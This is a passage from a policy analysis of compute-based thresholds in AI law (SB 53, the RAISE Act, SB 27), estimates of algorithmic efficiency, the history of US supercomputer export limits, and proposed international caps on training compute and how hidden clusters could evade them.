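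The second tier's revenue condition can exempt a well-funded developer from most public disclosure. A start-up with billions from investors but no product yet could train a model with 10^27 FLOP and have to publish little more than a list of the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. In New York, the penalties for breaking the transparency and reporting rules apply only to large developers, according to the text published by the New York State Senate, so a smaller company above the compute threshold has duties there but faces no fine for neglecting them.

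Even for large companies, SB 53 may change less than its list of duties suggests. The legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for what a company discloses. The law probably constrains these companies most where it adds to existing practice, by requiring incident reports and regular summaries of the risks of using models internally, and by making companies liable for false statements about safety or for departing from a published framework.

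### Reviewing the number

SB 53 requires a yearly review, but changing the threshold takes a new law. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act will include any recommended amendments in a yearly report starting in 2028. New York's financial regulator can also make rules to implement the act, though a rule probably couldn't replace a number set in the statute.

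In California's review, the department must consider how to keep the definition of a frontier model applying to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The largest known training run is already about five times the threshold, so this instruction favours raising it. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future, but left the problem to "additional legislation". If the department learned that a 10^25 FLOP model could help someone build a weapon, its instructions would not clearly require it to recommend a lower threshold.

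The department must also favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is simpler than a capability test and easier to apply before training. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that governments rely on self-reported compute figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

Federal law could lower the threshold. The department must align its recommendations with any federal definition that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. In October 2026, David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser on AI, objected to a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his warning that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Congress has not enacted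 that bill or another draft, described in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), that would block state laws on model development for three years.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. A good review of the threshold would measure both the size of the largest training runs and what a developer can build without exceeding 10^26 operations. The statute addresses only the first, and the rest of this section concerns the second.

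### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

One way to estimate algorithmic efficiency is to fit an equation to historical models. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), gathered more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. In simplified form, their equation for a model's loss is

L = E + A / (N e^{at})^α + B / (D e^{bt})^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is the number of years since a reference date. E is the error that would remain however large the model was. The terms e^{at} and e^{bt} express how much further each parameter and each token goes as methods improve. After t years, a developer can therefore reach the same loss with e^{at} times fewer parameters and e^{bt} times fewer tokens. Because training compute is about 6ND, the saving in compute is

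e^{(a+b)t}.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given loss halves about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year (interval 1.8 to 5.3). A similar regression on image classifiers by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) gives a halving time of nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months. Heim and Pilz also use the nine-month figure in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. Newer models are usually bigger as well as better designed, so these regressions can't cleanly separate the two causes of improvement.

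Controlled comparisons avoid this problem by training old and new designs to the same standard and counting the operations each one needs. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI used this method in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) and found that, by 2019, matching the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute. The compute required had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year. This is a direct measurement on a single test, so it has no statistical interval comparable to those of the regressions.

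*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* removed innovations from small language models to measure how much each had contributed. The innovations it tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain between 2012 and 2023, and adding others from the published literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Regression implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over the same period. Further experiments explained much of the difference by showing that the largest gains grow with the size of the training run. A hundredfold gain over eleven years is only 1.5 times a year, so the rate for a small developer may be much lower than at the frontier.

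The highest estimates come from benchmarks. An analyst notes when a model first reached a given score, then looks for the later model that matched it with the least compute. In Ball's example, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks about 18 months after its release in March 2023. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, a typical amount at the time, takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. That is a 28-fold reduction in 18 months, or roughly 9-fold a year.

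*The Closing Window* cites a figure of 60 times a year from a 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher of "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly later models match earlier ones with less compute. The analysis's title presents the number only as a possibility, and the rate can't have held throughout the life of the American threshold. After three years at that rate, two or three A100 chips running for a week could match a 10^26 FLOP run from 2023, but a model trained with so little compute would fall far short even of GPT-4.

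The estimates differ so much mainly because they measure different things. Regressions on loss measure improvements in how a model learns to predict text. Benchmark comparisons also reflect better data, distillation, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, all of which can raise a score without lowering pretraining loss. These comparisons also use the most efficient of many later models, and some developers train specifically for the tests. A small model can match GPT-4 at school mathematics while recalling far fewer facts. The estimates also cover different periods, and a regression that ends in 2023 misses reasoning models.

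The catch-up rate is closer to what a regulator needs, because a cheap model threatens public safety equally whether it became dangerous through a better architecture or through distillation. But the regulator would need the rate for dangerous abilities in particular, which general benchmarks may overstate. The table shows how far each rate loosens a threshold of 10^26 operations in two years. Costs again use Heim and Koessler's optimistic rental price, adjusted for cheaper chips.

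| Efficiency gain per year | Gain after two years | Compute to match a 10^26 FLOP run from the start | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (slow end of Ho and colleagues' interval) | 3.3 times | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP | $11 million |
| 3 times | 9 times | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $4 million |
| 5.3 times (fast end of the interval) | 28 times | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP | $1.3 million |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | $10,000 |

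If training efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a developer just below the threshold gets a result that would have taken 9 × 10^26 FLOP two years earlier. The rule has loosened considerably, but a company still needs a large budget to reach the original capability, and the training run would still exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If efficiency improves 60-fold a year, then after two years 146 A100 chips could reach the original capability in a week, which a university department could manage.

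### Capability that the count leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of training efficiency would miss some of what developers can do below the threshold. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and letting them run longer can improve the answer. A user can also ask a model the same question many times and keep the best result. American law does not count the extra compute these methods use after training, so a developer can train a smaller model and make up some of the lost capability when people use it.

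Post-training also adds capability with little compute. At the top of the range that Pistillo and colleagues cite, it improves performance as much as a 30-fold increase in training compute would, so a model pretrained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like one at the threshold that had no post-training. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but counting them helps little when they add a lot of capability with few operations.

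DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, combined several of these effects. It matched OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1, on several mathematics and programming tests. Its base model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula. Reinforcement learning added much less. A company could thus come close to the best reasoning models of a few months earlier with about a thirtieth of the compute needed to fall under California's law.

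Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capability, because most of the compute went into training the large model. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the EU counts compute used to generate synthetic training data. The American definitions don't mention it, and New York dropped its separate rule for distilled models in the March 2026 amendments. A company that distils its own large model is already a frontier developer because of that model, so the gap is for companies that distil somebody else's model, with or without permission.

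Reusing an existing model raises a similar problem. Suppose a company downloads an open model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and fine-tunes it with another 10^23. The total includes the original training run, so the result is still a frontier model. But both state laws define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. On a plain reading, the company that fine-tuned the model isn't a frontier developer and has no duties under either law, even if its changes removed the original safeguards.

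### Whether to keep compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against hard-coded thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Small models regularly outperform much larger ones from a year or two before. Fixing a number in law therefore requires more foresight than anyone has. She prefers thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes and combined with other indicators of risk.

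Newsom made a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047, asking whether regulation should depend on cost and computation or on a system's risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that somebody still has to decide which models to test for those risks. Testing every model for help with biological weapons would ruin many start-ups, and most of the models tested obviously couldn't provide it. The article proposes that developers above a compute threshold test their models, and that regulators restrict a model only if the tests find a risk. If one generation of models proves harmless, the threshold can rise before the next.

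This answers Newsom well but Hooker only partly. The two-stage system is meant to catch a dangerous ability when it first appears, probably in one of the largest models. It doesn't deal with the same ability appearing two years later in a model a ninth of the size. Whether thresholds should eventually rise as frontier models grow or fall as efficiency improves is the most important question for a threshold that has stayed at 10^26 since 2023, but *Transformer* explicitly sets it aside.

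Ball's objection starts with OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, released in September 2024 while SB 1047 was on Newsom's desk. He thought it likely that neither would have counted as a covered model, although the bill was meant to regulate the next generation of frontier systems. In his view, the bill was becoming outdated before it could become law. He also sees a general dilemma, because a fixed threshold would cover more and more small companies as compute gets cheaper, while a rising one would miss small models that match last year's large ones.

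Ball was probably right about those two models, but the leading companies kept building larger ones. xAI's Grok 4, a reasoning model, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the threshold. So far, the shift to reasoning has let companies behind the frontier, such as DeepSeek, build strong models while staying under 10^26, but it has not taken the largest developers out of scope. Ball himself considered thresholds a reasonable way to make a handful of leading companies tell the government about their plans, and SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure, is fairly close to that. His objection applies more strongly to laws that would impose heavy costs or restrict what developers may build.

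Ball also worries about *decentralised training*, which spreads one training run over several data centres. If each cloud company had to report customers above a certain amount of compute, a customer could easily avoid the rule by splitting the run into three or four pieces. SB 53 counts all the compute for a model, wherever it is used, so splitting a run doesn't change its legal status, but it does make the run easier to conceal. *Transformer* doubts that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That seems right for large American companies, but it is less reassuring about anyone who can train the same model for $4 million.

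### Adjusting the line for efficiency

One response is to lower the threshold as methods improve, which amounts to stating it in effective compute. Another is to keep 10^26 operations as the threshold for ordinary methods and also require a report from any company that reaches the same capability with less compute by using better methods. This would cover a company whose advance is not yet reflected in the industry average, which may be the company a regulator most wants to hear from.

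The usual objection to adjusting the threshold for efficiency is that complicated rules are hard to enforce. To apply a fixed threshold, an inspector needs to know how many chips a company used and for how long. An adjusted threshold also requires knowing how efficient the company's methods are, which companies keep secret and which there is no agreed way to measure. The size of the adjustment is uncertain too. Over two years, the interval in Ho and colleagues' estimate alone allows a threshold anywhere from 3.6 × 10^24 to 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and a company whose model fell in that range could reasonably dispute in court whether the law applied to it. Pistillo and colleagues add that an efficiency adjustment does not account for whether society has developed better defences in the meantime.

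A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations is probably good enough for a reporting duty if the duty is meant to cover the most powerful models of the day. A cap meant to stop anyone from reaching a given capability has to track efficiency gains much more closely. Early versions of SB 1047 also covered models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This avoids estimating efficiency gains but requires a capability test and a reference model, and a developer can't be sure of the result before training. *Transformer* calls the clause a bit of a fudge but supports it.

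### Covering developers instead of models

A law can also regulate companies instead of specifying which models to cover. Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), suggesting a trigger based on a developer's annual spending on AI research and development. Once a company meets the trigger, its duties can extend to everything it builds, including distilled models, reasoning models and models it uses only internally. The company can't avoid those duties by splitting a training run or stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

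The revenue condition in SB 53 is a partial step in this direction, but spending is a closer measure than revenue of what a company can build. California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced in December 2026, uses spending. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that its strictest limits would apply to a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past twelve months, counting compute and staff, and has trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP. Almost any company with such a budget would meet the compute condition, so in practice the spending condition decides who is covered. The start-up with billions in funding and no revenue, which escapes SB 53's main duties, would probably be covered by SB 27.

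Spending is easier to audit than efficiency, although companies would have some room to decide what counts as frontier research and which affiliate pays for it. The harder problem is that a fixed spending threshold loosens even faster than a fixed number of operations. If methods improve 3 times a year and compute per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, then after two years the same spending buys about 17 times as much effective compute. A developer spending $900 million would stay outside SB 27's strictest limits while its models overtook those of the companies the bill was written for. Lowering the threshold each year would correct for this, but it would also bring in companies that are nowhere near the frontier, which Ball and Sacks both want to avoid.

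## United States export limits on powerful computers

Compute thresholds for AI are only a few years old, but the United States applied a similar rule to computer exports from the 1990s. Companies needed a licence to export computers above a stated speed to countries such as Russia and China, because fast computers help with designing nuclear weapons, breaking codes and detecting submarines. As ordinary computers got faster, the government revised the limit seven times between 1994 and 2002, raising it almost a thousandfold in total.

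### Seven revisions

Under a 1984 agreement, the United States and Japan controlled the ten or so fastest computers by name. In 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials could calculate a computer's rating from its hardware alone, using a formula called composite theoretical performance, without running any software on it. MTOPS measures a computer's speed, unlike AI thresholds in FLOP, which count total operations.

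The limit soon affected companies that had never considered themselves supercomputer makers. When Bill Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked him to raise the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments, describes the exchange. The table shows the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. It combines figures from that study with later ones from official reviews and from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress.

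| Date | Limit | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS | |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | 7.7 times |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 2.2 times |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | new unit |

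From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. It required no licence for exports to Western Europe and Japan, and essentially banned exports to countries such as Iran. The limits in the table applied to the third tier, about fifty countries including China, Russia, India and Israel. Until August 2000, military buyers there faced lower limits, starting at 2,000 MTOPS.

Between 1994 and 2002 the limit rose by an average factor of 2.4 a year, but very unevenly. It stayed the same for three and a half years after January 1996, and then the government raised it five times in thirty months. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1996 limit would have covered many home computers. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them.

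### Testing whether a limit can work

Goodman and colleagues argued that an export limit makes sense only if important military problems require fast computers, some countries of concern could use such computers, and governments can control who gets them. They used one number to represent the need for fast computers and another to represent the ability to control them.

The lower bound, L, is the speed of the most powerful computer that governments can't keep from countries of concern, including any that those countries build themselves. Computers are hard to control if they are small and cheap, dealers have sold thousands of them, and buyers can upgrade them without the maker's help. Goodman and colleagues assumed that such machines became uncontrollable about two years after they first shipped, once a second-hand market had formed.

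The upper bound, U, comes from military uses. The researchers asked engineers for the weakest computer that would do each job, and U is the lowest of these requirements that still lies above L. A limit T is viable if

L ≤ T ≤ U.

T is the performance above which the rule restricts exports, L is the performance of the most powerful computers that foreign buyers can get despite the rule, and U is the lowest performance above L that a sensitive use requires. If T is below L, the rule burdens exporters without keeping computers from anyone. If T is above U, the rule lets through machines that a foreign military needs and could not otherwise get. If no sensitive use requires more than L, no limit can work.

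In mid-1995, the most powerful computers whose export could not be controlled were multiprocessor servers, which ran at about 4,200 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The next group of military uses, which included radar imaging and the development of acoustic sensors, required at least about 7,000 MTOPS. A viable limit therefore lay between 4,200 and 7,000 MTOPS. The actual limit was 1,500 MTOPS, little more than a third of the lower bound, so it was not viable.

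Goodman and colleagues also projected that L would reach 4,800 MTOPS in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997, by which time many of the uses around 7,000 would no longer be controllable. The next group of uses started at about 10,000, so the viable range would shift to between 7,600 and roughly 10,000 in 1997. Better algorithms gradually reduced the computing power a given job needed, as they do for AI, although faster computers kept making new military uses possible. By 1995, basic nuclear weapons design and code-breaking, two of the original reasons for the policy, could be done on computers whose export could not be controlled. Goodman and colleagues recommended repeating the test at least once a year.

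The weak point of the test is L. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the study in *Export Controls* (1998) and found no empirical evidence that these computers were uncontrollable. For example, the study had said that tracking becomes difficult between 200 and several thousand units, but it had not estimated what tracking would cost. GAO also found that countries in the third tier could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without restrictions. L therefore depends partly on how much a government is willing to spend on enforcement, and a government that wants to help its exporters has a reason to set L high.

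The government used the study selectively. Its 1996 limit for civilian buyers, 7,000 MTOPS, was at the top of the viable range. The limit for military buyers, 2,000, was well below L, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it. Export licences for computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Unlicensed sales remained a problem, and in 1998 an IBM subsidiary was fined $8.5 million after seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

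### Congress asks for reasons

In November 1997 Congress tightened the procedure without changing the limits. Exporters now had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country in the third tier. If any department involved objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The president could raise this notification level without congressional approval, but only six months after sending Congress a written justification. The justification had to address whether foreign companies already sold computers between the old and new levels, what military uses such computers had, and how those uses would affect American security.

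In August 2000 the licensing limit rose immediately to 28,000 MTOPS, but exporters had to keep reporting sales above 12,500 MTOPS until February 2001. Congress shortened the notice period to 60 days in October 2000.

GAO repeatedly found the president's justifications inadequate. The August 2000 justification mentioned 22 military uses, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), but Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) had listed 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of those, 47 ran on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the government was releasing. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) made similar criticisms of the increase to 85,000 MTOPS.

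The increase to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 followed a request from an industry coalition. The president's report predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available by early that year, and named ten companies. For GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), auditors contacted all ten and found only one was making such a server. Commerce officials had not formally studied foreign availability because, they said, industry had made its case informally. The old limit was also doing little to hold back sales. In 2001 the department received only 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15 of them.

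The government thus erred in both directions, since the limit was years behind the market in 1995 and ahead of it in 2002. Goodman and colleagues observed that officials tended to put off reviews until industry pressure had built up. This is understandable, because particular companies lose sales when a limit is too low, while the risk from a limit that is too high falls on nobody in particular.

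The Defense Department objected in 2006 that listing every military use was impractical, because there were so many and computing changed so fast. This is a reasonable complaint about the law, but it does not excuse doing so little, since Goodman and colleagues had examined a useful sample of applications in about three months.

### Linking small computers

The limit applied to individual computers, but a buyer could link several smaller ones into a *cluster*. In India, for example, the safeguards on an American supercomputer delivered in 1986 kept most scientists from using it, so Indian engineers built their own machines from processors on general sale. Their Param 8600, introduced in 1992, linked 64 processors and had a peak speed of roughly 1,500 MTOPS, nearly eight times the export limit at the time.

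By 1999, clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. The fastest mass-market processors of August 2000 ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so about twenty of them would have matched that figure if their speeds simply added up. Yet the government had just set the limit for a single machine at 28,000 MTOPS. A limit of 70,000 would not have solved the problem, because a buyer could have added more processors to a cluster, and controlling the parts would have meant controlling personal computers.

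A cluster is less useful than a single machine with the same rating. In the mid-1990s, the connections between clustered workstations were ten to a hundred times worse than those inside an integrated system. Clusters therefore did well on problems that split into independent pieces but badly on others, such as weather prediction. Goodman and colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the military research and development programmes they examined could manage with clusters or networks of uncontrollable computers.

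In 2000 GAO called the controls ineffective because of clustering, but two years later it criticised the president's report for ignoring how hard clusters were to operate. These criticisms are compatible because the limit could no longer keep a determined country from getting the computing power, but still made that power harder to use. Raising the limit gave up this advantage.

### Replacing the unit

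MTOPS also became a poor measure of individual computers' performance. The rating depended mainly on how fast a processor's clock ran and ignored factors such as how quickly it could fetch data from memory. Experts who met in December 1997 found that delivered performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. Two equally capable machines could therefore fall on opposite sides of the limit.

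GAO recommended in December 2000 that the government look into alternatives. In 2002 the Commerce Department replied that replacing MTOPS would require a change in the law. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 33 countries had been coordinating their export controls, agreed on a new formula in December 2005. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) published the American rule on 24 April 2006. The new measure, *adjusted peak performance*, counts high-precision additions and multiplications per second. It gives extra weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. The aim was to separate specially built supercomputers, which governments could still control, from commercial machines, which they could not.

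The new limit uses a different unit from the old one, and there is no fixed conversion between them, so the text of the rule doesn't show which limit is stricter. According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), Commerce had licensed 29 computers with extensive conditions since the previous increase, and 28 of them would not have needed a licence under the new limit. GAO could not determine from the government's records why the new limit was set at 0.75 weighted teraflops.

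### From selling computers to training models

The export rule differed from AI thresholds mainly in that it governed sales of hardware, and it became hard to enforce when sellers no longer knew where their machines ended up. An AI law puts duties on the developer, so a company that trains models openly has to comply however many chips are on the market. Such a company can't avoid the duties by linking small machines, because the law counts their combined compute. Mistakes in setting an AI threshold are also easier to correct. A government can't recall an exported computer, but it can lower a threshold again and restore the duties for models still on sale. It can't restore them for copies of open models that people have already downloaded.

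Goodman and colleagues' test is still useful when developers would try to evade the law. In this case, L is the largest training run a developer could carry out unnoticed, and U is the compute needed for a dangerous capability. Suppose that U is a hundred times L, that algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, and that L rises with the computation available per dollar, which doubles every 2.1 years. The gap then shrinks by a factor of about 4.2 a year and closes in a little over three years. More dangerous capabilities may well have appeared at the frontier by then, so a threshold could still be worth having, but it would no longer control the capability that prompted it.

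Every revision of the export limit between 1994 and 2002 raised it, so the record offers no example of officials lowering a threshold because methods had improved, which an AI regulator may have to do. The European Commission's power to amend its threshold and California's yearly review give officials a regular occasion to reconsider the number. But the export law required reasons for each change, and the increases went ahead even though GAO kept finding those reasons inadequate, so a duty to give reasons is weak if nobody can block a change that lacks them.

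A threshold's unit may be harder to change than its number. More than five years passed between GAO's recommendation to look for alternatives to MTOPS and the rule that replaced it. The American state laws on AI set their unit by statute, so each state would have to pass new legislation to change it.

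## Proposed international caps on training compute

Several research groups have proposed international agreements that would cap the compute used to train a model. The European and American thresholds do not limit how large a model a company may train. A fixed cap would allow more capable models as training methods improve, so officials would have to keep lowering it. That works only as long as inspectors can still find the hardware someone could use to train a dangerous model.

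### The drafts and their figures

The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to open its code and data to officials, use only approved methods and get written consent from American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. The threshold for banning further training of existing models would be lower, at 10^23 FLOP, because many strong models are already public and cannot be recalled.

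The MIRI draft would also restrict hardware. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days to find existing clusters and move them into such facilities, and would track new chips from the factory onwards.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "Compute Pause Button" and give 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling. They would build more of the monitoring into the chips. A chip could count its own operations and stop at a limit, or need a new licence from a regulator each time it used up its allowance. A registry would record chip production and sales, and cloud companies would check who their large customers are. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that a developer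 could split a large run into pieces that each stay under the limit, and that somebody might forge licences. Licensing through a software update could be ready within a year but would be fairly easy to tamper with, while tamper-proof counters need several years of research.

The proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures. Two of the four are described above. The other two, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, would both ban training above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence from 10^25. The largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times the MIRI cap of 10^24, but a cap of 10^27 would not yet have stopped any known model. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because they wanted a safety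 margin in case training methods improve.

### Why the cap has to fall

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI uses the MIRI draft as a model to examine how governments could lose the ability to enforce such a regime. Better algorithms cause two problems. A developer in a monitored data centre could train a dangerous model without exceeding the cap, so officials would have to lower it. Developers could also train such a model on clusters too small to require monitoring, and lowering the cap would not stop those runs because officials would not detect them.

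To keep blocking models of the same capability, a cap has to fall as fast as training efficiency improves. If efficiency tripled every year, the MIRI cap would have to drop from 10^24 FLOP to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after two years. Scher and colleagues point out that the largest cluster exempt from monitoring would have to shrink at the same rate.

Officials would first have to notice that the cap had loosened. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using a broad set of capability tests and lowering the cap when a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. They would not ban models based on test results, because tests can miss unknown dangers, but they think tests are good enough to calibrate the cap if regulators leave a wide safety margin. Under the MIRI draft, officials would get their evidence from models that developers train with permission, using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. That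 evidence would be incomplete because those developers are allowed to use only approved methods, and a secret project with better methods could be far ahead of anything officials had tested.

Who can change the cap matters as much as the evidence for changing it. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts revise the cap regularly and leave regulators free to act quickly, much as the European Commission can amend its threshold by delegated act. Under the MIRI draft, the head of a technical body could change the cap at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. A government that wanted more room for its own developers could therefore block every reduction, and the cap would become looser in effect each year without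 any vote to loosen it.

### How small a cluster inspectors can find

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing the misuse of declared chips, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the cap falls. Inspectors can watch declared chips however low the cap is, and new chips come from only a few factories, but inspectors can find a hidden cluster only if it produces signs they can detect.

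A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant, which is unusual for a building of its size. A facility with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. In one test on satellite images, a program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100s. They caution that this is based on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But a government trying to conceal a site might hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

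At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s would perform 10^24 operations in about 28 hours. Satellites are therefore almost useless for enforcing the MIRI cap against a government that cheats. Scher and colleagues rely on each country to search its own territory, using compulsory reporting, sales records and interviews with data centre technicians. These searches might well uncover a company with 20 or 30 undeclared chips, though they expect even this to be hard. They concede that the searches may not be enough if a government sabotages its own, so they add spying, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice for that case.

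### How long a cap of 10^24 operations could last

Suppose that a dangerous model takes exactly 10^24 FLOP when the MIRI agreement begins, and that a violator can keep a secret run going for six months. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed, would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. In six months they would perform a quarter of that. If F is the number of operations the hidden hardware can perform in six months, C is the compute a dangerous model needs at the start and g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year, the violator succeeds after

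t = ln(C / F) / ln(g) years.

The table uses the lowest and highest efficiency rates that *The Closing Window* cites, of which the higher probably overstates progress in dangerous abilities.

| Hidden hardware | Operations in six months | Time left at 3-fold a year | Time left at 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 1.6 × 10^26 | none | none |
| 16 H100s | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.3 years | 4 months |
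| One H100 | 1.6 × 10^22 | 3.8 years | 1 year |

At the slow rate, the 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters no longer offers protection after about fifteen months, whatever the cap is by then. The coalition could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, and extending this to single chips would gain another two and a half years at the slow rate or eight months at the fast one. The next step would be to monitor ordinary computers. *The Closing Window* gives a single consumer graphics card as an example of hardware at which control through compute would probably become infeasible.

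The result depends heavily on how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. If it takes 10^27 FLOP instead of 10^24, every cluster in the table would get there 6.3 years after reaching 10^24 at the slow rate, or 1.7 years after at the fast rate. A single chip may also lack the memory to train a large model, which would make the date in the last row later.

Linking clusters makes a cap on training compute less strict in practice. Ten groups of 16 H100s connected over the internet could perform 10^24 operations in 73 days if the connection didn't slow them down. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind in which training achieved similar results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. The MIRI draft would ban research on such methods, but companies are publishing it now.

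Chips that count their own operations would help with small clusters, since the limit would apply wherever the chip was, but they may come too late. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. Even the shortest total, five and a half years, is longer than any period in the table.

### Whether a cap would slow the research that erodes it

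The example assumes that efficiency grows at a fixed rate, but researchers need compute to find better methods, so a cap could also slow the efficiency gains that weaken it. Barnett's 2025 list of 36 pretraining innovations is the most direct evidence on how much. It draws on Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and three earlier models they were based on, all of them open and publicly described in detail. For each innovation, Barnett went back to the original paper, added up the compute for every model trained in its experiments and noted how fast the hardware was. Some papers did not give enough detail for both figures.

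The original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed hardly any operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of the nine still needed a large cluster. ZeRO, for example, which spreads a model's training over many chips, used hardware about as fast as fifty H100s.

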